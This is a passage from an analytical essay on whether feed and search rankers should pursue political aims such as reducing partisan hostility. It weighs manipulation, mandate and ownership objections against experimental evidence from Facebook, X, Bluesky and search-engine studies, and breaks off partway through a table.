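An editorial can persuade readers to respect their opponents by giving reasons, which readers can weigh and reject. A feed can also make readers feel warmer towards their opponents by moving angry posts down, but those readers don't know that anyone is trying to influence them and are given no reasons to weigh. In *Online Manipulation* (2019), Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in how people make decisions. If manipulation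 is wrong because it bypasses people's judgement, it is still wrong when done for a good purpose.

In 2014, Facebook published an experiment on 689,003 users. For one week in 2012, it had withheld some cheerful or gloomy posts from their feeds to see whether their own posts would change in tone. The effect was tiny, but the experiment caused an outcry because Facebook had altered the feeds without telling the participants.

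Experiments on hostility give the critics some support. In Jia and colleagues' work, readers objected more to visible warnings than to downranking, which they couldn't see. Critics can also question whether warmer feelings are always an improvement. If the other party has tried to overturn an election, its opponents may have good reason to feel cold towards it. A feed that raises their warmth by six degrees, as in the replication, changes that judgement without improving it.

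The charge of manipulation is weaker against a rule on outputs. If a platform announces that no side may fill more than 75% of a feed, users can see the rule and complain about it. A system that engineers adjust until users' attitudes move is much closer to manipulation, and disclosing it in terms of service that few people read would hardly change that.

### Who may define healthy politics

Voters can't remove the people who set Facebook's ranking weights the way they can remove a government. Critics therefore argue that a platform has no mandate to decide what healthy politics looks like, particularly as citizens disagree about it. The AAPA score, for example, counts opposition to bipartisan cooperation against a post. Voters may have principled reasons for wanting their party to refuse a compromise, and a platform that used the score would be taking a side in that dispute.

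In discussing false news, the political scientist Francis Fukuyama says he wants to reduce the power of large platforms without giving anyone a new power to clean up political debate. Miller, in *Middleware Could Give Consumers Choices Over What They See Online*, quotes him as saying, "We don't think that kind of power is safe for anyone to deploy."

Many Americans share part of this concern. *Majority of Americans Say Social Media Companies, News Outlets Have Too Much* (St. Aubin, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey from June 2026 in which 69% of adults said social media companies have too much power and influence in politics, and 6% said they have too little. But the question was about power in general, which companies also have when they rank by engagement. A majority (55%) also said news organisations have too much power, so the result partly reflects a wider distrust.

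An elected government has a better claim to a mandate, but it also gains the most from a favourable definition of harm. Australia's Digital Duty of Care Act, passed in November 2026, requires online services to reduce foreseeable harms. According to ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law, putting Big Tech at risk* (2026), the opposition leader, Angus Taylor, called the act "a blank check for political censorship". The American ambassador warned that vaguely defined harms would lead platforms to censor lawful speech.

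### The interests of owners and users

A third argument rests on property and free association. In *The Possibility and Defensibility of Nonstate "Censorship"* (2022), the philosophers Andrew Jason Cohen and Andrew I. Cohen argue that private owners can censor and are often entitled to. A socialist magazine may refuse conservative articles, and a law that forced it to print them would make it spread views it rejects. In the United States, the First Amendment gives this argument legal force. Users have a similar interest. Someone who follows twenty accounts from one party has chosen whom to listen to, and a quota of opponents' posts overrides that choice.

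The argument from property is a reason not to compel companies, but it isn't a reason for them to leave political aims out, since an owner is also free to promote democracy. Brown replies that owners of spaces open to the public have duties to the people who use them, and those duties would also limit the owner's freedom. The argument from users' interest is harder to answer because it applies whether a government or the company imposes the quota.

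### A tool that can change hands

The last argument is that someone else could take control of the platforms. In *How to Save Democracy From Technology* (2021), Fukuyama, Barak Richman and Ashish Goel compare the platforms' power to a loaded weapon on a table, which the next people to sit there might use even if those sitting there now never would.

On the day of the 2010 congressional elections, Facebook showed about 60 million Americans a reminder to vote, with pictures of friends who had already voted. Researchers estimated that the reminder led to about 340,000 extra votes. The legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain pointed out in 2014 that a company could show such a reminder only to supporters of the candidate it preferred, and that nobody outside the company would notice.

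Ranking by a political score would be easy to redirect. If a new owner made the penalty weight, λ, negative, the same code would promote hostility instead of reducing it. If the score comes from a language model, the owner could rewrite the prompt to flag criticism of the government instead of insults to opponents, and the system would apply the new definition to every post.

Owners can also abuse a feed that ranks by engagement. Elon Musk had engineers promote his posts in 2023 without using a democracy score. But political labels on every post add a danger, because the labels make it easy to suppress one kind of opinion across a whole platform. If a ranker never assessed political content, a new owner would at least have to build that capability first.

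### Simpler feeds and user controls

The simplest alternative is a chronological feed, which shows posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first. It makes no predictions and needs no definition of good politics. The social network Mastodon uses this order for its main feed, and several large platforms offer it as an option.

Another possibility is a feed that doesn't use profiling, which means it ignores what a user has clicked on or watched. It can still rank posts, for instance by popularity in the user's country. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to offer such a feed. Removing profiling prevents the system from exploiting one person's weaknesses, but the feed can still favour whatever provokes the most people.

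Australia's new law lets users choose their default feed. Platforms will have to notify new and existing users and ask whether they want the app to open on personalised recommendations or on posts from the friends and creators they follow, according to the Prime Minister of Australia's *My feed, My Way* (2026). GeekRadar's *Australia's online safety vote puts the default social feed in users' hands* (2026) points out that this choice settles whose posts appear but leaves the platform free to order them as it likes. In November 2025, for example, X began using its AI model Grok to rank the "Following" feed, though users could switch back to the newest posts first. The Australian government has announced a twelve-month transition, and the minister has yet to make the detailed rules.

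Platforms can also offer controls within a feed, such as muting a topic or asking for less politics. Stray and colleagues caution that users can feel in control without having control. They cite research in which controls that did nothing made users more satisfied, and other research in which users didn't notice the large effects of controls that worked. A platform could therefore satisfy its users with a control that barely changes the feed.

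Companies seldom publish how many people use these options, which makes it hard to tell whether people reject them or have never found them.

### Letting users choose who ranks

Middleware takes ranking away from the platform. *Shaping the Future of Social Media with Middleware* (Hogg and DiResta, 2025) defines it as open third-party products and services that users can select and combine. *Reimagining Social Media Through Middleware* (Singh, 2025) describes the aim as a marketplace for recommender algorithms that runs on top of social media platforms. One user might pick a ranker that favours local news and another might pick a bridging algorithm, and each would have consented to the aims of the one they picked.

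Bluesky already works partly this way. Anyone can run a custom feed on their own server. When a user opens the feed, the server sends Bluesky an ordered list of post identifiers, and the app fetches and displays those posts. The person who runs the feed may use any rule, from "newest posts about birds" to a neural network. Bluesky passed 40 million accounts in late 2025, including those of people who have never opened a custom feed, whereas more than three billion people use Facebook each month.

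Users could also combine several rankers. *New Logics for Governing Human Discourse in the Online Era* imagines a feed in which news organisations such as The New York Times and Fox rate posts, and each user decides how much weight to give them. Suppose that the Times rates post P at 0.9 and Fox rates it at 0.2, while post Q gets 0.6 and 0.7. A user who gives the Times a weight of 0.6 and Fox a weight of 0.4 sees Q first:

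P: 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62

Q: 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.64

A user who gives them weights of 0.9 and 0.1 sees P first, with a score of 0.83 to 0.61. The tool can therefore widen or narrow what people read, depending on the weights they choose.

Middleware depends on the platform's cooperation. Block Party, a service that filtered harassment for Twitter users, suspended its Twitter product in 2023 after Twitter changed the terms and prices for access to its data. Singh argues that the law must compel platforms to give all middleware providers the same access and ban platforms from offering their own recommenders. Without such rules, she expects power to become concentrated again. But the ban would override the owners' freedom that the property argument defends. Middleware also raises a privacy problem, because a ranker may need to read posts by a user's friends, who never agreed to share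 them with it.

### What people say they want

In a 2026 poll, Americans preferred chronological feeds to algorithmic ones by 46% to 26%, according to YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm*. The heaviest social media users preferred algorithmic feeds, by 44% to 38%. Support for chronological feeds would therefore be lower if the poll weighted answers by hours of use instead of counting each person equally.

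Sky TG24's *Feed social* (2026) suggests that frequent users adapt to the algorithm and learn to like it. Another possible explanation is that people who already like the algorithm use social media more. Age also complicates the comparison, since Sky TG24 reports a strong link between age and the preference for chronological order.

People are less keen on having somebody else choose for them. YouGov's *Social Media Preferences* asked about each method separately in 2023, and 76% rated chronological order as good, compared with 48% for an algorithm and 35% for selection by an editorial team or a trusted user. This gives the mandate argument some support, although a penalty on hostile posts leaves users much more choice than an editor would.

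Platforms say that users' behaviour contradicts these answers. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?* that Meta and other companies have repeatedly said that engagement falls when people get a chronological feed. Engagement may well fall, but that doesn't show that users prefer the algorithm, because people often engage with posts they would rather not see.

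### Whether any order is neutral

The usual reply to the critics is that every ordering favours something. Stray and colleagues observe that it may be impossible to build a system that avoids bad results without defining good ones, because a recommender needs an objective. A platform that drops its democratic aims but still ranks by engagement continues to affect politics, and its users can't see how. Twitter's engagement algorithm made readers feel worse about the other political side. The manipulation argument therefore can't justify keeping an engagement feed unchanged.

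The reply is less convincing against a chronological feed. Such a feed does favour some people, but any user can state its rule and predict what it will do, and nobody chose the rule to change users' opinions. The manipulation argument concerns only covert steering, which is different from favouring something.

Still, the bias can be large. In a chronological feed, an account's share of the posts is

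share = its posts per day ÷ posts per day from all the accounts the user follows

Suppose a user with a chronological feed follows 100 accounts, of which 99 post once a day and one, run by a party activist, posts 50 times. The activist supplies 50 of the 149 posts, or 34% of the feed, and could raise that to 50% by posting 100 times. A daily limit of five posts per account would cut the share to 5%, but a platform that adds such a limit has started to decide how much weight each speaker gets. The example defeats the claim that chronological order treats speakers equally, but it doesn't show that the platform should go on to judge their opinions.

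Defaults are a bigger problem for those who rely on user choice. Suppose people have the preferences YouGov found, but only one in ten of those who want a different feed changes the setting. If the algorithm is the default, 4.6% of people end up with a chronological feed. If chronological order is the default, 2.6% end up with the algorithm. Either way, more than 95% get whatever the platform chose for them. Adding a menu therefore doesn't solve the platform's mandate problem, although asking everyone directly, as the Australian law requires, can reduce it.

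Even letting users opt out may not be enough. Pearlman (2026), in *Australia unveils landmark Bill to let social media users opt out*, reports that most experts would have preferred recommendations to be off until a user asked for them. Rashina Hoda, a professor of software engineering at Monash University, told him that social media encourages inertia. Analysts also said that platforms had got around the EU's rule by making the option hard to find. Changing the setting may not undo the algorithm's influence either. *X's algorithm may influence political attitudes* (Nature Asia, 2026) describes an experiment in which effects lasted after users returned to a chronological feed.

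Middleware has a different weakness. People may choose filters that make divisions worse. Georgetown University, which supports middleware, acknowledges the risk of stronger echo chambers, and *Middleware and the Illusory Promise of End-User Control* (2025) argues that middleware doesn't give users the control it promises. Evidence from Twitter supports these doubts, since the feeds that Milli and colleagues simulated from readers' stated wishes kept about as many attacks on the other side.

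This doesn't weaken the manipulation argument, since someone who picks a partisan filter knows what they are getting. But it does limit what consent can justify, because readers can accept a feed's effects only for themselves, not for a refugee whom their neighbours have learned to hate. User choice can't replace a constraint against harms of that kind, and the critics' better arguments are about who sets the constraint and whether everyone can see it.

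## Whether changing a feed changes political attitudes

The dispute over political aims in ranking matters only if feeds influence their readers. If they don't, limiting hostile or one-sided posts achieves little, and critics need not fear manipulation. Equal access to job adverts or voting information would still be worth protecting, but most other constraints assume that what people see affects what they think.

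Comparing heavy and light users of social media can't show whether changing a feed changes political attitudes, because people with strong political views may use social media more. Researchers therefore change the feeds of randomly chosen users and later compare their survey answers with those of users whose feeds stayed the same.

### Taking the algorithm away

During the 2020 American election, Meta let academics experiment with the feeds of Facebook and Instagram users who had agreed to take part. For *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), Andrew Guess and colleagues studied about 23,000 people on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram, and gave some of them a chronological feed for three months. Those users spent much less time on the platforms. They also saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, although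 on Facebook they saw less uncivil language. The chronological feed had no detectable effect on affective polarization or political opinions.

Guess and colleagues also removed reshared posts from some Facebook users' feeds for three months. According to *Reshares on social media amplify political news* (2023), those users saw much less political news and knew less about current events, but their opinions did not change. Nyhan and colleagues cut content from like-minded sources and found no measurable effect on attitudes either.

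These results are good evidence against large effects over three months, but weaker evidence against small ones. In a simple comparison of two groups of 11,500 people each, researchers would miss a true effect of 0.03 standard deviations more than a third of the time.

Meta's involvement also limited the research, because the academics could test only changes that the company had approved, according to The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*. Meta also took emergency measures against misinformation around the election, and Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues argued in 2024 that these made the control group's feed unusual. Most participants had used Meta's algorithms for years, so the experiments showed what happens when people stop using an algorithm, which may differ from what happens when they start.

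### Turning the algorithm on

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested the effects of switching from a chronological feed to an algorithmic one and of switching the other way. In the summer of 2023, X let users choose between the two, with the algorithmic feed as the default. The researchers recruited active American users through the polling company YouGov and paid them to use a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who finished the study, 76% had been using the algorithmic feed before it began.

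The experiment compared people who switched feeds with people who kept the same feed, separately for the 1,206 who began with a chronological feed and the 3,759 who began with the algorithm. The table gives the differences in SD. For political views, positive numbers mean more conservative views.

| Outcome | Switching the algorithm on | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | +0.14* | −0.06 |
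| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11* | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Trump was unacceptable | +0.08* | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12* | +0.01 |
| All views on policy and current events | +0.12* | +0.02 |
| Partisanship and affective polarization | 0.00 | 0.00 |

\* Significant at the 5% level.

An effect of 0.12 SD is small by the usual rule of thumb, but it is noticeable in the answers to individual questions. About 25% of the people who switched to the algorithm considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Switching the algorithm off changed none of these views, and the result was similar on Meta's platforms in 2020.

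To explain the difference, Gauthier and colleagues used a browser extension to collect the first 100 posts that some participants would see under each setting. Conservative posts made up 15% of the chronological feed and 17% of the algorithmic one, while the share of liberal posts hardly differed. Between the chronological and algorithmic feeds, the share of posts by political activists rose from 22% to 27%, and the share by news organisations fell from 27% to 11%. An earlier study had found that Twitter's algorithm favoured right-wing content even before Elon Musk bought the company.

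The researchers suggest that the effect lasts because people follow accounts they discover through the algorithm. If it shows someone a post by a conservative activist and they follow that activist, the activist's posts will keep appearing in their chronological feed after they turn the algorithm off. Participants who switched to the algorithm did follow more conservative activists (by 0.18 SD). As a result, the share of posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feeds was 9 percentage points higher than in the feeds of people who had never switched. Long-standing users of an algorithm would already follow such accounts, so switching it off would change less.

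Experiments in which people left Facebook altogether fit this explanation, because leaving cuts people off from the accounts they follow as well as from the algorithm. One such experiment in 2018 reduced political polarization.

The explanation is plausible but unproven. The researchers inferred that the effect persists, because they never switched the algorithm on and then off again for the same person. Their data on followed accounts cover only 556 of the people who began with a chronological feed. Because the algorithm was X's default, many of those people had probably used it before. They had also chosen to avoid it, and such people may react to it differently. Adjusting for age, education and similar traits didn't change the results, but they couldn't adjust for personality.

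The effect also seems to depend on party. Republicans and independents accounted for most of the change in views, although the algorithm altered Democrats' feeds more. Conservative posts rose from 5.4% to 9.3% of the political material Democrats saw, and from 52.4% to 54.2% for everyone else. The sample is too small to be sure of the party difference, but the pattern suggests that a politically slanted feed mainly persuades people who are already receptive.

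If a feed does change attitudes through the accounts people follow, a limit on the posts in the feed would protect new users better than existing ones. A developer would also have to consider which accounts the platform introduces people to.

### Moving hostile posts up or down

A chronological feed differs from an algorithmic one in many ways. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed only how many posts expressing antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity (AAPA) people saw. *Science* published the work in 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*.

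The researchers did not need X's cooperation because participants installed a browser extension that intercepted their "For You" feed and sent it to a server. There, a language model checked each political post for the eight AAPA variables. A post counted as AAPA if it expressed at least four. The server then reordered the feed and sent it back.

The study covered 1,256 Democrats and Republicans in July and August 2024. After three days with unchanged feeds, each participant spent a week in one of two experiments. In the first, the researchers moved AAPA posts far down the feeds of about half of the 727 participants. In the second, they gave about half of the 529 participants extra AAPA posts that matched their own politics, taken from other participants' feeds. The others in each experiment kept their normal feeds.

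The day after the experiments ended, people who had seen fewer AAPA posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer on the 100-degree feeling thermometer towards the other party than their control group did. People who had seen more felt 2.5 degrees colder than theirs. The 95% confidence intervals run from 0.2 to 4.1 degrees of warming and from 0.2 to 4.8 degrees of cooling, so either effect could be very small. But both were in the direction the researchers had predicted, which makes chance a less likely explanation. Members of both parties reacted similarly.

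Surveys placed inside the feed also found that people were about 5 points less angry on a 100-point scale when they saw fewer AAPA posts, and about 5 points angrier when they saw more. The effects on emotion had disappeared by the final survey.

The estimated effects weren't proportional to the changes in the feed. Moving AAPA posts down cut exposure to them by 91%, while adding posts raised it by 23%, yet the two changes affected warmth about equally. The added posts may have had a stronger effect because all supported the reader's own side. The estimates are also imprecise enough that the true effects could differ a lot. Either way, a developer can't assume that halving the number of AAPA posts would produce half the benefit of removing them.

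Three quarters of participants said the extension had not affected their experience of X. This makes it less likely that they gave the answers they thought the researchers wanted. It also supports the critics' point that a feed can change how people feel without their noticing.

The experiment was short, and it covered only people who used X on a computer and had at least 5% political content in their feeds. It also ran during unusually tense weeks of that summer, when Joe Biden left the presidential race and a gunman tried to kill Trump.

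### Five rankers on three platforms

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* tested whether such effects last for months and occur on other platforms. Jonathan Stray and colleagues held a competition for new ranking algorithms, picked three entries and added two of their own. From September 2024 to February 2025, their browser extension applied the five algorithms to Facebook, X and Reddit. The sample was 9,386 Americans, including a control group of 2,729 who kept the platforms' own rankings.

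The table describes the rankers and gives their effects in standard deviations. The polarization index combines feeling thermometers with questions about how comfortable people would be with friends from each party. User experience includes learning something useful or seeing content that is bad for the world.

| Ranker | What it did | Polarization | User experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments that showed traits such as curiosity, compassion or reasoning | −0.015 | −0.025 |
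| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults, threats and moral outrage | −0.042* | −0.016 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced the most political fifth of posts with ones that defied party stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both parties to value | −0.011 | −0.010 |
| Add News | Added posts from 95 reliable outlets of varied politics, up to 15% of the feed | −0.044* | −0.068* |
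| All five together | | −0.027* | −0.038* |

\* Significant at the 5% level.

To challenge a stereotype, a post might report that Texas, a conservative state, produces more solar energy than liberal California.

Together, the rankers reduced the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and the other party by 1.5 degrees, from about 40 to 39. The research team points out that this gap has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year in the United States, so the reduction equals two and a half years of growth. That comparison makes the effect sound larger than it is, and the reduction on its own is not significant at the 5% level.

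The result for the whole index is significant, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.004 to 0.05 SD. It was also one of ten preregistered main outcomes, and it would not remain significant after a strict correction for ten tests. All five estimates point towards less polarization, which provides some extra support, but they share a control group, so they aren't independent.

The results don't show which ranker is best, because the differences between them could be due to chance. The study's abstract attributes the improvement to "bridging content", but the two rankers that relied on it alone had the smallest estimated effects, and neither effect was statistically significant. The evidence for moving hostile posts down or adding reliable news is somewhat stronger.

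The researchers found no significant effect on well-being, empathy for the other party, support for political violence or beliefs about how much the other side supports it. Add News did not even improve people's knowledge of the news. General trust in other people rose slightly. Jia and colleagues had found a similar pattern with mock feeds.

Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, about 45% removed it within a week or did not qualify for the sample for other reasons, and only 3,739 answered the last survey. People left at similar rates whichever ranker they had, so the comparison between groups is still fair, but the results come from users who were unusually willing to stay in the study.

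The treatment was also weaker than "six months" suggests. Three of the rankers started only in October, and the last survey took place in January, so that survey measured the effects of about three to four and a half months of treatment. The extension worked only on computers, where participants averaged about 8.5 minutes a day on the three platforms. Half of them had said they spent more than 90 minutes a day on social media, so most of what they saw probably never passed through a ranker.

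### The cost in time and enjoyment

A company that ranks by engagement will want to know how much engagement it would lose with a different ranking. The table shows how each ranker changed the minutes per day that people actively spent on each platform.

| Ranker | Facebook | X | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.37* | +0.48* | −0.22* |
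| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.46* | +0.36* | −0.14 |
| Diverse Approval | +0.06 | −0.51* | +0.01 |
| Add News | −0.38* | +0.19 | −0.04 |

\* Significant at the 5% level.

For all five rankers together, the team reports a loss of 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.20 on Reddit, and a gain of 0.32 on X. These figures may not represent all five, because they are almost identical to the team's figures for the two Uprank Bridging rankers combined. A simple average of the five rankers' results gives a loss of 0.29 minutes on Facebook and 0.12 on Reddit, and a gain of 0.13 on X.

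Participants spent only about 5.5 minutes a day on Facebook on their computers, so losing 0.37 of those minutes would cut their time by about 7%, which matters to a company that sells advertising. The gain on X shows that a less polarizing feed doesn't always reduce the time users spend. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge team says in *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* that it doesn't know why the platforms differed. Some people may have moved from Facebook to X. Among participants who hadn't used X before the experiment, time on Facebook hardly changed.

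Piccardi and colleagues reported no significant effect on time spent, likes or reposts in the 2024 version of their paper. According to The Decoder, in the version published in *Science*, people shown fewer posts expressing antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity spent slightly less time on X and liked fewer posts. Platforms therefore can't assume that such a change won't reduce engagement, although the losses seem modest.

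The rankers also made people's experience of social media slightly worse, mainly because of Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. The team suggests that news about the other party may be depressing even when it reduces hostility, and that the team had no chance to refine the rankers with users first. Add News and Challenging Stereotypes both added posts from accounts that people had not chosen to follow, and Challenging Stereotypes removed other posts to make room. Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic reduced polarization by a similar amount without significantly reducing satisfaction, using only posts that the platform had already selected.

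### What people believe about one another

A feed could also affect politics by giving people a false picture of what others think. William Brady and colleagues tested this on Bluesky, where researchers can build their own feeds without a browser extension. In *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* (2026), they randomly assigned 2,000 American Democrats and Republicans to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election. One ranked posts by predicted engagement and one was chronological. The third limited posts from the most prolific accounts, moved toxic posts down and promoted constructive ones.

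Compared with the chronological feed, the engagement feed contained 5% more posts that were emotional, moralising or about conflict between groups before the election, and 23% more afterwards. After the election, its users also rated the other side's dislike of them about 4.5 points higher on a 100-point scale. Their own political opinions did not become detectably more extreme.

The redesigned feed had 6–7% less of this kind of content than the engagement feed. It improved people's understanding of what others considered acceptable in political discussion, but did not significantly change how much dislike they perceived. Northwestern University (2026) reports that the redesign did not hurt users' overall experience, unlike some of the rankers in the larger trial. The study had enough participants to detect an effect of about 0.2 SD, so it could easily have missed one as small as 0.03.

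*Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized*, from the University of Copenhagen, describes an online experiment by Jason Burton and colleagues on beliefs about political and social questions rather than feelings about people. The researchers had 500 Americans vote on 72 short posts about six topics, then used the votes to build feeds of three posts, ranked in five ways. Another 1,000 people stated their beliefs before and after reading the feeds.

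A feed of posts that the reader's own political side had liked produced the most polarized and least accurate beliefs. Posts that both liberals and conservatives liked increased agreement on some topics, while a ranking designed to improve group judgement made factual beliefs more accurate. Participants still found the engagement feeds more insightful, so satisfaction is a poor guide to whether a feed informs people. But participants read only three posts and the researchers measured their beliefs immediately, so the experiment provides little evidence about the effects of months of ordinary use.

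### Why the experiments disagree

Piccardi and colleagues' study and the Meta study of chronological feeds changed different things, so their results conflict less than an expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain suggested. On Facebook, the chronological feed reduced uncivil language but added political posts and untrustworthy sources, and those changes could have offset each other. Reducing the number of like-minded sources doesn't necessarily remove insults. Piccardi and colleagues directly targeted posts likely to make people dislike their opponents. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge team gives a similar explanation for why its results differ from Meta's.

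People's feelings seem able to change even after years of using an algorithm. Most people in Piccardi and colleagues' experiment had presumably used X's algorithm for years, yet their feelings changed within a week. This is consistent with the idea that an algorithm's effect persists through the accounts people follow. A chronological feed still shows everything those accounts post, whereas a ranker that moves hostile posts down does so regardless of who wrote them.

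The outcomes differed too. Gauthier and colleagues found changes in views on policy and current events but not in affective polarization. X's algorithm in 2023 showed people more conservative posts, which might well change their opinion of an investigation or a war without making them dislike anyone more. Piccardi and colleagues changed the amount of hostility in people's feeds and measured warmth towards opponents. A constraint on hostile posts could therefore achieve its aim while the feed still pushed people's opinions in one direction.

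Even the thermometer results are hard to compare directly. Piccardi and colleagues' 2.1 degrees are a change in warmth towards the other party, while the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's 1.5 degrees are a change in the gap between people's warmth towards the two parties. The Challenge team nonetheless describes the two results as similar. In its study, which ran longer, people became slightly warmer towards the other party and slightly cooler towards their own, in roughly equal measure. Their warmth towards the other party therefore rose by perhaps 0.7 degrees, a third of the effect in the shorter study.

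Part of the effect may wear off over several months. The longer study also reached people who used the platforms less, and several of its rankers didn't target hostility. Testing the same ranker for both a week and several months would separate these explanations, but nobody has done this yet.

Some of the disagreement comes only from imprecise estimates. Gauthier and colleagues' estimate for partisanship and affective polarization has a margin of error of at least 0.03 SD, so it doesn't rule out an effect as small as 0.027 SD. Together, the experiments are consistent with small effects of feeds on hostility but give little reason to expect large ones within a few months.

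### From individual users to a whole platform

A small average effect can still involve many people. Suppose people's gaps in warmth toward the two parties follow a bell curve with the average and spread found in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, and everyone's gap falls by 1.5 degrees. The share of people with a gap above 75 degrees would drop from about 16% to 15%, which is about a million people on a platform with 100 million American users. But each person's gap would have shrunk by only 1.5 degrees, and the experiments don't show that such a small change affects how anyone votes or treats their neighbours.

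The effect might be larger if a platform changed its ranking on phones as well. Participants had to do at least 30% of their social media use on a computer. If a participant did exactly 30%, and the effect grew in proportion to the share of use that the ranker covered, full coverage would raise it from 0.027 to 0.09 SD. That is still less than half of what researchers usually call a small effect. Piccardi and colleagues' results give reason to doubt that effects grow in proportion to coverage.

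The team adds that people who are less polarized share less polarizing material, so changing everyone's feed could have effects that spread from user to user. Experiments on scattered volunteers don't measure this spread or changes in what people post. Both effects could increase the benefit, as the team expects, but posters who learned to get around the classifier could reduce it.

The team also calls the effects of an algorithmic change permanent and "potentially compounding". It contrasts them with one-off measures, such as conversations between opponents, which reduce polarization by an average of 5.4 degrees before the effect fades. A platform can keep a ranking in place for years, but the published estimate combines the pre-election and January surveys, so it doesn't show whether the effect grew, held steady or shrank between them.

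To test these expectations, researchers could change the feeds of whole groups of connected users, such as everyone in a randomly chosen town. Platforms can do this easily, but outside researchers can't. Members of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge team are building GreenEarth, open-source software for offering modified feeds on Bluesky and related apps. It could reach people on their phones, but if users chose the feeds themselves, researchers would again have to separate a feed's effect from the traits of the people who choose it.

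## Search engines and AI answers, where the user asks first

A platform can replace one political post in a feed with another without failing the user, who hasn't asked for anything in particular. But people who use a search engine have said what they want. If someone searches for a party's manifesto and the first result is a rival's attack on it, the search has failed, however balanced the page is. A rule that no side may fill more than 75% of a feed would force such mistakes if it were applied to search results.

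People can judge whether a page answers a query, which gives search developers a standard that recommendation feeds lack. But the wording of a query often implies a view of the world. "Vaccines cause autism" and "vaccine safety trials" match different pages, even if the search engine knows nothing about the people who typed them. Developers have to decide whether to return results for the query as worded or for the question behind it.

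### How the order of results affects voters

The psychologist Robert Epstein (not the Epstein of the X audit) and Ronald Robertson published the best-known experiments in 2015, and Epstein reprinted the paper in *America's Digital Shield* (2023), his testimony to the US Senate. They built a mock search engine with 30 real results about the two main candidates in Australia's 2010 election. American participants read short biographies, said whom they would vote for, searched for up to 15 minutes and then answered again. Everyone could reach the same 30 pages, but one group saw those favouring Julia Gillard first, another saw those favouring Tony Abbott first, and a control group saw the two kinds alternate.

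After three small laboratory tests, the researchers ran the experiment online with 2,100 people. In the two biased groups, 701 of 1,400 people at first chose the candidate their ranking favoured. After searching, 961 did, an increase of 37%. Only 8.6% showed signs of noticing the bias, which the researchers had disguised by putting one opposing result in third place. They then tested 2,150 Indian voters during the 2014 election, using the three main candidates. The increase was 10.6% among these voters, who knew the candidates well.

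In *Watching the watchers*, the computer scientist Katharina Zweig considers these figures greatly exaggerated. The measure adds up the shifts towards every candidate, she objects, although a real manipulator would favour only one. It also compares new supporters with the favoured candidate's earlier supporters instead of with all voters. The 260 extra votes in the American experiment came from 19% of the people in the biased groups, and the 77 in India came from 3.6%. Zweig puts the Indian effect at 2–4% of voters, depending on the candidate. Epstein and Robertson could raise their Indian figure to almost 20% only by leaving out 56 people who had moved away from the favoured candidate.

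Their measure is still useful for estimating a change in the winning margin. If two candidates start level and 18.5% of voters switch, the margin becomes 37 points, because each switch takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other. Epstein and Robertson therefore estimate the largest margin that a biased ranking could overturn as

margin = share of voters online × share of those who are undecided × increase in votes

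If 80% of voters are online and 10% of those are undecided, the 10.6% increase found in India amounts to less than one percentage point. That could decide a close election, but only if every undecided voter online saw the biased results and the effect lasted until polling day. The researchers measured the effect immediately after the search and acknowledge that it may be temporary. *The "multiple exposure effect" (MEE)*, a later study, reports larger shifts after repeated exposure.

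The order of search results may not itself change people's attitudes. In *This Is Not What We Ordered*, Draws, Tintarev and colleagues (2021) gave people with mild opinions on debated topics a balanced set of results in more or less biased orders. Attitudes changed about equally whatever the order. An exploratory analysis suggested that people adopt the view that dominates among the pages they read. This is compatible with Epstein and Robertson's finding if order matters mainly because it affects which pages people reach. Many people would have stopped partway through Epstein and Robertson's long list, before they reached pages arguing the other side.

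*Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)* (Epstein, Robertson and colleagues, 2017) repeated the experiment with 3,600 people, using the 2015 British election, and also tested warnings.

| What participants saw with the biased results | Increase in votes for the favoured candidate | Participants who showed awareness of the bias |
|---|---|---|
| No warning | 39.0% | 8.1% |
| A banner naming the favoured candidate | 22.1% | 21.5% |
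| The banner, and a label beside each result | 13.8% | 23.4% |

Among people who weren't warned, those who noticed the bias moved even further towards the favoured candidate than those who didn't. In other work, the researchers suggest that people trust a search engine's ranking so much that they take a high position as a sign of merit. Only alternating the results removed the effect completely, which is unsurprising, since an alternating list favours neither candidate.

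### What Google shows and what people choose

These experiments show what a biased search engine could do. Robertson, Green and colleagues (2022), in *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search*, later used a browser extension to record the Google results that Americans saw around the 2018 and 2020 elections, the results they followed, and the other sites they visited. According to Stening (2023), in *New research pushes back against charge that Google search engine creates partisan*, the study had 275 participants for the 2018 election and 418 for the 2020 election, and *Nature* published it in 2023.

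The researchers scored each news site from −1, if only Democrats shared it on Twitter, to 1, if only Republicans did. The table shows the difference between the average strong Republican and the average strong Democrat, from the 2022 version.

| News sites | 2018 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
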